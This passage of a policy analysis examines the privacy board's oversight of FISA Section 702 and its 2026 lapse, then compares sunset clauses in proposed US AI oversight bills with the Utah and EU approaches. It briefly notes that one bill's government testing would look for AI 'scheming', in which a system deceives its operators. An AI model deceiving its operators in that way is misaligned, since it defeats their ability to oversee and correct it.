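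The 2007 statute gives the board access to relevant records from any executive agency and lets it interview officials. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board reports this to the agency's head, who must make sure the board gets access. To obtain records from outsiders such as phone companies, a majority of the board's members must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must tell Congress about a refusal. But the Attorney General also oversees the FBI, whose searches the board reviews, and might not want to help an investigation that could embarrass the FBI.

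Although the board had permanent status, Congress used an intelligence bill in 2015 to cut off the board's access to information about covert action.

### A power with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, with the help of American phone and internet companies. The agencies also collect some Americans' messages, because foreigners write to Americans. The FBI and other agencies can then search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year, but critics have long wanted Congress to require a warrant for these searches.

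The agencies badly want to keep their Section 702 power. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Expiry date | State of the board | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Four new members, no chairman | Renewed for five years, unchanged |
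| December 31, 2017 | One member | Short extension, then six years with modest changes |
| December 31, 2023 | Five members and a critical report | Short extension, then two years with new rules for FBI searches |
| April 20, 2026 | One member and a favourable staff report | Two short extensions, then a lapse on June 12 |

Congress made the most changes to the rules for FBI searches the one time the board had all its members. That fits the idea that a deadline makes lawmakers listen to an overseer, but four cases are too few to prove it. The FBI's misuse of the data had also become public by then, which probably influenced both the board and Congress.

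### The reports and the 2024 renewal

The board published its first report on Section 702 in July 2014, three and a half years before the section was next due to expire. The report followed a public scandal in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed details of the surveillance. The board judged the core of the programme lawful and valuable, and recommended ten changes. By early 2016, it reported that agencies had at least begun to act on all of them. The scandal and a working board had therefore brought about some change without an approaching vote.

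The second report came out in September 2023, three months before the law was due to expire. By three votes to two, the board recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' communications. Beth Williams, one of the two Republican members, voted against the recommendation. A warrant requirement failed in the House in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

The renewal Congress passed that month relied instead on supervision within the government. Under the new rules, FBI staff need approval before they search for an American, and the Justice Department audits every such search. Outside lawyers must take part in the court's annual review. The law also banned "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from that person.

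These rules addressed problems that the board had examined, but it is unclear how much credit the board deserves. The NSA had already stopped "abouts" collection in 2017, and the surveillance court observed in 2025 that the renewal had codified some of the FBI's existing reforms. Congress also expanded the agencies' power by letting them use Section 702 against international drug trafficking, widening the definition of companies that must help, and calling for searches to vet foreign travellers.

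FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's staff found that 98.5% of those searches followed the rules in the first months under the new law. If that rate held in 2025, about 110 searches broke the rules that year. These figures are reliable only if the FBI recorded every search, and a March 2026 court ruling cast doubt on whether it did.

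### What the agencies disclosed before the votes

When an agency needs Congress to renew a power such as Section 702, it has a reason to explain how it uses that power. In 2012, intelligence officials let Senator Ron Wyden disclose that the surveillance court had found at least one case of unconstitutional collection. Before the 2024 renewal vote, court opinions showed that FBI staff had improperly searched for people connected with the January 6 riot and the 2020 racial justice protests. In spring 2026, the agencies published compliance figures, fact sheets and their annual count of searches.

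But the agencies also had a reason to withhold bad news. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but criticised the programme's search filters. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises press reports that the filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the 2024 law requires. None of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings.

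The law gave officials 180 days to publish the ruling or a summary, so the deadline fell almost five months after Section 702 was due to expire. They missed it, and the ruling was still secret in mid-November, when Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, described a new attempt to renew Section 702. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that searches made through the filters were left out of both the audits and the official count. If so, the fall in searches since 2023 may be smaller than it looks.

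A board with access to classified records is well placed to check claims like these before Congress votes. PCLOB published its third report on April 2, about two weeks after the ruling, when only one member remained. The full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the report. The staff concluded that the 2024 reforms were working and that the country was safer with Section 702. They worried that FBI employees might avoid useful searches for fear of making a mistake. Their summary referred to privacy risks from the FBI's "previous use" of a filter function.

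Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", after Williams, the remaining member. The criticism may be too harsh on the staff, because the Justice Department's inspector general had also found that widespread improper searches appeared to have ended. But the board had no other member to dissent or propose a warrant requirement, as the majority had done in 2023. Some of the staff's own figures also deserved more attention. FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

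### The lapse of June 2026

President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal of Section 702 without changes. House leaders first proposed a five-year extension with revisions, then the 18-month version, in votes that ran past midnight on April 17. *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block the shorter renewal. Congress settled for a ten-day extension, then postponed the deadline again to June 12.

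According to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*, Congress was close to a three-year deal when Trump said he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, in charge of the intelligence agencies. Democrats feared that Pulte would misuse Americans' data. On June 11, the House voted 218 to 198 against an extension to July 2, which needed a two-thirds majority, and Wyden blocked other extensions in the Senate. The law expired the next day. It was the first lapse since 2008, apart from a few hours in 2024 when Congress missed its deadline.

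Surveillance continued after the June lapse because the court's March approval remains valid until March 2027. Some phone companies had warned that they might stop taking part after a lapse because they could face lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). But agencies that obtain a fresh approval shortly before the law expires can keep collecting for months, so the lapse put much less pressure on them than the statutory date suggests.

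The Senate confirmed a different intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in July, but that did not settle the dispute. Trump began insisting that Congress pass his elections bill along with any renewal. Then Democrats won majorities in both houses for the Congress that starts in January 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to add a renewal to the annual defence bill before then, because he expects the new Congress to pass a very different version. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reported that more than two dozen advocacy groups have asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill.

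### A permanent board without a quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum. It has lacked a quorum for about eight of the nearly 19 years since January 2008, when the terms of its first members ended. The Senate did not confirm enough new members until August 2012, and the board was again without a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) blamed the slow appointments under presidents Bush and Obama on a lack of cooperation between the parties.

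After the 2017 loss, Congress used the next Section 702 renewal, in January 2018, to let the remaining members hire staff when the board had no chairman. In October 2024, the board adopted a policy to prepare for another shortage. Williams has explained that the policy lets the staff continue their analysis, and the board publish it, as long as one member remains. This keeps experienced people at work, but it also lets one member preside over reports that used to need a majority.

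In January 2025, the White House demanded the resignations of the board's three Democrats and then dismissed them. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, was about to leave anyway. Edward Felten's term was ending, but he could stay for up to another year, according to The Record. Travis LeBlanc had three years left. Without the dismissals, Felten, LeBlanc and the remaining member, Beth Williams, would have been just enough for a quorum.

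Felten and LeBlanc sued, and in May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to reinstate them (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). But the order would have protected Felten only until January 2026, when his extra year ran out. The board would have lost its quorum before the April deadline unless Trump had nominated someone and the Senate had acted quickly. A president can therefore disable this board by letting members' terms run out without nominating replacements. Members of the nuclear waste board, by contrast, can stay until they are replaced.

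The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the reinstatement on July 1, 2025. In its order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the court noted that the board's statute does not expressly restrict removals. The Supreme Court has sometimes inferred a restriction for bodies that decide cases as courts do, but the privacy board only analyses and advises. The judges also gave no weight to the loss of the quorum, because the Supreme Court had not accepted a similar argument from two larger boards.

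### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to rule on a related dispute. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that presidents must be able to remove subordinates who exercise presidential power, because that keeps those officials accountable to the president and the president accountable to the voters. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling put the president above the other branches, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

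The ruling overturned nearly all of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected independent commissions. An exception may survive for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). In October, the Court declined to hear a case from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving in place a ruling that Congress could not protect that board's members either.

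The privacy board seems a better candidate for the exception, because it cannot issue orders or enforce any law. But in its 2025 order, the appeals court described the board's members as principal officers who report only to the president, unlike the prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson*, whom the Supreme Court treated as an inferior officer. The exception also matters only if Congress meant to restrict removals. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the fired members' lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress showed this intent when it took the board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

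If the exception holds, a watchdog that only investigates and reports might have members whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Its members would probably lose that protection if it gained a binding power to stop payments, because it would then look much more like an agency that exercises executive power. The Civil Rights Commission, whose members have been protected from arbitrary dismissal since 1983, may depend on the same exception.

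### Moving the deadline to the power

When the surveillance power has an expiry date and the board does not, a deadlock in Congress helps legislators who dislike surveillance rather than those who dislike oversight. Agencies also have a reason to cooperate with the board, because its criticism could lose them votes for renewal. If the board needed renewal instead, its members might soften a report to avoid angering the agencies' supporters in Congress.

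The best example involves Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a different surveillance power. In January 2014, a divided board concluded that Section 215 gave the NSA no sound legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision expired on June 1, 2015, and Congress revived it the next day with a law that ended the bulk collection. The board was one of several influences, since an appeals court had ruled against the programme in May and President Obama also wanted it changed. But because the provision was expiring, legislators who wanted to keep the programme unchanged had to pass a bill, which they were unable to do.

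Critics of this arrangement can point out that Congress often postpones the decision. It has passed at least four short extensions of Section 702 since 2017, none of which changed the rules for searches. The full renewal in 2012 changed nothing, and the one in 2018 changed little. Legislators can also put an extension in a defence or spending bill that few colleagues are willing to defeat, as Himes now proposes.

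Campaigners for a warrant requirement see more value in the delays. In *Keep Pushing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the ten-day extension of April 2026 as extra time to fight for one. The record partly supports him. The short extension at the end of 2023 led to new limits on the FBI four months later, and those of 2026 led to a lapse. Critics probably gained more from each result than they would have under a permanent law. But they still have no warrant requirement, and a dispute over one appointment contributed as much to the 2026 lapse as the rules for searches did.

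The bigger weakness is that the deadline on Section 702 does nothing to keep the board working. Congress had to decide whether to renew the law in 2017 and 2026, when the board had only one member. Congress could link the two by letting the surveillance court approve another year of collection only if the board has a quorum. A president who wanted the surveillance power would then have to nominate members. Senators who opposed surveillance could try to block it by refusing to confirm them, so the law would also need to let existing members stay until they were replaced. The president could still dismiss members, but dismissing so many that the board lost its quorum would put the surveillance power at risk.

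## AI oversight proposals with expiry dates

Congress set an expiry date for the Section 702 surveillance power but made the privacy board permanent. It has not yet faced that choice for advanced AI because no federal statute creates an overseer, though members of Congress have drafted three proposals for one. A Senate bill of September 2025 would end its testing programme after seven years. A House draft of June 2026 would end most of its rules after three years. The FRONTIER Act, which the same House members introduced seven weeks later, sets no end date for its overseer, but each emergency order against a developer would expire within 45 or 90 days.

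All three overseers would have strong powers over AI companies but no legal independence from the executive branch. Each would be part of a cabinet department and answer to its secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will.

### Seven years of testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. The full text appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and would work as follows:

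1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy secretary sets up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.
2. Every developer of a covered system must take part, including one that has only begun preparing to train it. On request, developers must hand over the system's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model.
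3. The programme tests for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who operate it. The developer receives a formal report.
4. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with step 2. Each day of violation brings a fine of at least $1 million.
5. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and updates it at least once a year.
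6. The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

The watchdogs in earlier sections needed a court or a congressional committee to act when someone refused them records. A developer that refused the Energy Department would be barred from selling its model. It could still sue, as Louisiana's voting registrars did, but would risk at least $365 million in fines over a year of litigation. Those fines would remain due after the programme expired, because a general federal law, 1 U.S.C. § 109, preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute unless that statute expressly provides otherwise. The government could therefore collect old fines in year eight, but probably could not demand new records.

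The deployment ban depends on whether a developer takes part and supplies information, not on whether it passes the tests, so a company could receive an alarming report and still release the model. "Deploy" means giving access to people outside the company, so the ban does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

Of the three proposals, S. 2938 follows the learning argument for sunset clauses most closely. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions. The plan must cover standards, licensing, the monitoring of computing hardware and the possible need for a new agency. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If the programme opened on day 90, its staff would have been testing for nine months when the plan fell due. Congress would then receive up to six annual updates before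 the programme closed, although the sixth would arrive only about a week before then if the department used all the time the bill allows. The bill does not require Congress to vote on the plan or its updates.

The sunset clause ends "the program", but the duty to participate and the ban on deployment are in a different section, which has no expiry date. Read literally, the bill would bar a developer from releasing a model until it had taken part in a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the duties as ending with the programme, but Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence. The bill also has no rule for the weights and training data that the department would hold by then, so copies of the most valuable American models could remain in its files after the programme's office closed.

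Seven years is a long time to keep a fixed technical threshold. The Energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution, which faces the same obstacles as a bill. Congress would therefore have to legislate both to update the threshold and to renew the programme. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the legislative tracker PolicySoup, still listed the bill, S. 2938, as in committee in June 2026.

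### A three-year statute for CAISI

The Commerce Department already has an office that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that CAISI exists because Lutnick created it, and that legislation would give it a statutory basis. Without one, a future secretary could close the office without asking Congress. CAISI has served as the government's voluntary testing ground, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, so developers can decline to take part.

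Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for a long-term CAISI in January 2026. On June 4, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would use text from an earlier bipartisan bill to put CAISI in statute under a director appointed by the Commerce secretary. But CAISI would have this statutory basis for only three years.

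The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions an expiry only for the part that overrides state laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a three-year sunset on much more of the draft: all the CAISI provisions, the transparency rules, the audits and a duty to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI only from 2027 to 2029, which fits Cato's reading.

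Congress would still have to appropriate that money, and it can also fund CAISI without the draft. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the proposal, referred to his work to secure more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 spending bills. After a lapse, the Commerce secretary could probably keep CAISI running as it does now. CAISI would lose the power to license auditors, the right to charge fees to auditors and large developers, and the special pay rates for technical experts.

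The draft's main duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Most businesses that only use AI would face none of them, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI.

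Congress would compel developers to give the auditor, a private firm, access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and then report to CAISI. The government would mostly see what the firm reported. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI could also order an extra audit after an incident.

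### How much Congress would learn in three years

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require developers to use a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. If the first round of audits came at month 12, the next three would follow at months 18, 24 and 30. A fifth would be due at month 36, on the day the requirement expired, so Congress could count on only four.

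If committees started work on a renewal a year before the deadline, they would have only two finished rounds of audits, and perhaps a third. The first would largely record what companies had been doing before auditing began. If the audits found nothing wrong, that could mean that developers were careful or that the auditors were still learning the job, and three rounds would not be enough to tell which.

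Even this timetable assumes a quick start, with CAISI writing licensing rules, judging applications and approving enough firms within the first year. The later FRONTIER Act allows more time, giving officials 180 days to write the rules and the largest developers up to a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one is licensed. If the first licence came three months after the rules, developers would have until month 21 to hire an auditor, and the first reports could arrive as late as month 27. A three-year law on that schedule would produce about two rounds of reports before it expired.

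### Whether state laws would revive

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would stop states from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws to developers. This override of state law, called preemption, would end after three years.

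The sponsors' summary gives that end date but no rule for what happens to the blocked laws. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy law had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which came back into force when Congress repealed the federal one. By the same reasoning, the state AI laws would become enforceable again at expiry without a new vote, provided that the states had not repealed them. A developer could use the phrase "continuing in effect" to argue otherwise, so a sentence on revival would be useful here too. The revived laws would also be old, because states could not have passed new ones of this kind in the meantime.

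If Congress did not renew the federal law, developers would escape its audits but again face several state laws, including an Illinois law that requires independent audits of its own. Developers that want a single national rule would therefore have a reason to support renewal. The contractors and agencies that SIGAR audited had no such reason to want it to survive.

Developers would gain even more from a bill that renewed the override and dropped the audits. Negotiations in the third year would determine whether the two provisions stayed together. Legislators who want to protect state laws would instead have an incentive to let everything expire, which might end the federal audits as a side effect.

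### Arguments for the three-year limit

Supporters of an expiry date can point out that AI changes quickly and that licensed private auditors are an untested way to oversee AI models. Virginia considered a similar system in 2026 and decided to study it first. If the auditors turned out to be too close to their clients, a deadline would force Congress to choose something else.

The draft has other ways to keep up with the technology, which weakens the argument that rapid change calls for a sunset. The Commerce secretary could write new rules, and from January 2028 CAISI would recommend changes to the main definitions every year. CAISI could also revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods had become obsolete. These provisions would let officials update the details without putting the whole system at risk, so a sunset adds something only if the basic structure might be wrong.

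Political compromise is probably a better explanation for the three-year term. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on a much wider range of state AI laws. Its supporters cut the term to five years to win a deal, but the Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. A shorter and narrower override of state laws was easier to defend, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. Once the override had an end date, developers could reasonably object to keeping the federal duties after losing protection from state ones. This explanation is inferred from the deal's terms, since the sponsors did not publicly justify the sunset when they released the draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest when she said that the bill "ensures Congress remains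 engaged as this technology continues to evolve".

The expiry date did little to win over opponents. The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day the draft came out, in its *STATEMENT* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### Arguments against it

Cato's greatest concern about the draft is that most of its governance structure would wind down after three years, leaving the system to "the whims of volatile political winds". The objection is more telling because Cato usually argues for less regulation. Cato wants companies to have published rules they can plan around.

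Cato argues that a stable system of reports and audits would replace improvised government decisions. Its example of such a decision is an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' use of the AI developer Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic announced the directive on June 12, 2026, and cut off every customer to be sure of complying, because the order was so complicated. If the system of reports and audits lapsed, officials would have to improvise again.

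Staffing would also suffer. CAISI needs people whom AI companies want to hire, which is why the draft includes special pay rates. An expert who joined a year after enactment could count on those rates for two years at most. Little of the Recovery Board's specialist team survived its closure, and expertise in AI probably goes out of date faster than expertise in fraud analysis.

The auditors are private firms, so the deadline would affect investment as well as recruitment. A firm would have to hire AI specialists, build secure facilities and obtain a licence to sell about four rounds of audits to a handful of clients. Some firms might decide this was not worth the cost, and Congress would then judge the system on a small, inexperienced market. This is a version of Gersen's warning that people who expect a law to expire will put off adapting to it.

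A renewal in year three would also face pressure from the industry. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include AI investors and executives, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Other parts of the industry favour stronger rules, and Anthropic has funded a rival group. Developers could offer to support a renewal in exchange for fewer audits or narrower access to records.

### The FRONTIER Act

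On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925, which they developed from the wider June framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no expiry date for the bill's overseer, audits or override of state laws.

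| | S. 2938 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Energy secretary | CAISI, in Commerce | New Under Secretary, in Commerce |
| Who examines developers | Government testers | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors for the largest |
| Power to halt a model | For refusing to take part | None listed for CAISI | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
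| State AI laws | No override | Three-year override | Override with no end date |
| End of oversight | Seven years | Three years for most provisions | None |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) gives the rule-writing and licensing powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors' summary does not mention CAISI, so CAISI would still need a separate bill to gain a statutory basis.

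The Act's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework is adequate. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation when corrective action is compulsory.

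The bill's time limits apply to its most drastic power. If the Commerce secretary finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary can restrict or suspend its development, release or use inside the company. The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, which lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A developer that applied on day 10 might get a decision on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order. A secretary who missed that window could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

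A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at the time. The secretary would need a final order and three renewals to keep a model off the market for a year. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

Putting an expiry date on emergency orders seems better than putting one on the whole office. An emergency order rests on facts that can change within weeks, such as a flaw that the developer has since repaired, so it makes sense for the restriction to end unless someone justifies it again. The overseer's staff and records remain in place for the next case. The weakness is that the same person issues and renews the order. Congress receives a copy within three days but does not vote on it. A federal court can, however, strike down a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

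The Act also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another improvised order like the one in June if it were based substantially on such a risk.

The FRONTIER Act has scheduled reviews instead of a sunset clause. The Under Secretary must review the framework rules every year and the size thresholds every two years. The Government Accountability Office must report annually on whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent of the industry. None of these reviews can end the system. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a dangerous model needed less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to pass a law to cover it.

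The permanent override of state law bars states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors say it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If a later administration left the Under Secretary's post empty or Congress cut its budget, those laws would stay blocked while federal oversight weakened, a risk the June draft largely avoided. State attorneys general could still sue developers under the federal Act, but they depend on the Under Secretary to write the rules and license the auditors. Congress could guard against this by making the override lapse if the federal assessments stopped for, say, a year.

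### Departmental control and public money

The Energy and Commerce departments have other interests in AI. Commerce promotes American industry, and Energy's national laboratories work with AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation.

The drafters had few alternatives. In spring 2026, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, IAPP reported. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect an overseer with such binding powers from dismissal, even one outside a department. The private auditors are the most independent part of the House proposals because the president cannot fire them, but each developer chooses its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules and makes auditors immune from most lawsuits over disasters involving the models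 they assess. That immunity may attract more firms to auditing, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

None of the three proposals gives its overseer the power to recommend withholding public money. The June draft comes closest, as the federal cybersecurity agency would consult CAISI about grants to the maintainers of critical open-source software. Outside these proposals, a December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

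A recommendation to withhold payment would matter less to large AI developers than it did to the contractors SIGAR oversaw in Afghanistan. Those contractors depended on federal payments, while the developers earn most of their revenue from private customers, so a ban on releasing a model would hurt them far more than losing a government contract. An overseer could still usefully advise agencies not to buy a model that had failed an audit, which would require no new power over the company.

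### Utah and the European Union

Utah has already renewed an AI office. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect on May 1, 2024, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce and was set to expire a year later. The legislature meets only from January to early March, so it had to judge the office after about nine months. It moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027.

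The office runs a "learning laboratory", in which companies can test AI products under agreements that relax some rules or penalties. It chose mental health as its first subject, and in the same 2025 session the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots. Legislators had learned something about AI before they voted, but nine months was too short to learn much about the office itself. The renewal is also weak evidence of whether legislators would renew a watchdog. Companies give the Utah office information to get these agreements, so few of them would campaign to close it. They would probably fight harder against an office that demanded their model weights.

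The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies on review clauses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model and request access to its source code, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the office nor these powers have an expiry date. Article 112 of the Act sets a series of evaluations instead:

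| Deadline | What the Commission must evaluate |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI |
| August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
| August 2031 | How well enforcement has worked |

One part of the EU AI Act has a time limit. For five years from August 2024, the Commission may update certain technical provisions, such as the threshold for the most powerful models. That power then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, whereas under an American sunset it would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

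The European approach protects staff and investigations if a deadline is missed. Its weakness is that the Commission evaluates its own office and also proposes EU laws. If the Commission concluded in 2028 that the AI Office was working well, the Parliament could complain but could not introduce a bill to change the office. S. 2938 also lets the Energy secretary evaluate the department's own programme, but Congress could respond by refusing to renew it.

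### After the midterm elections

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies and must be reintroduced.

The new Democratic majorities in both houses will give more influence to the members of the House Democratic commission who rejected the June draft, and will probably make a permanent override of state laws harder to pass. The FRONTIER Act also has Democratic sponsors, and any AI bill will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, as well as President Trump's signature. An end date on the override would be an obvious concession to the states' defenders. The June draft paired that concession with an end date for the overseer, and negotiators would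 have to decide whether to link the two again.
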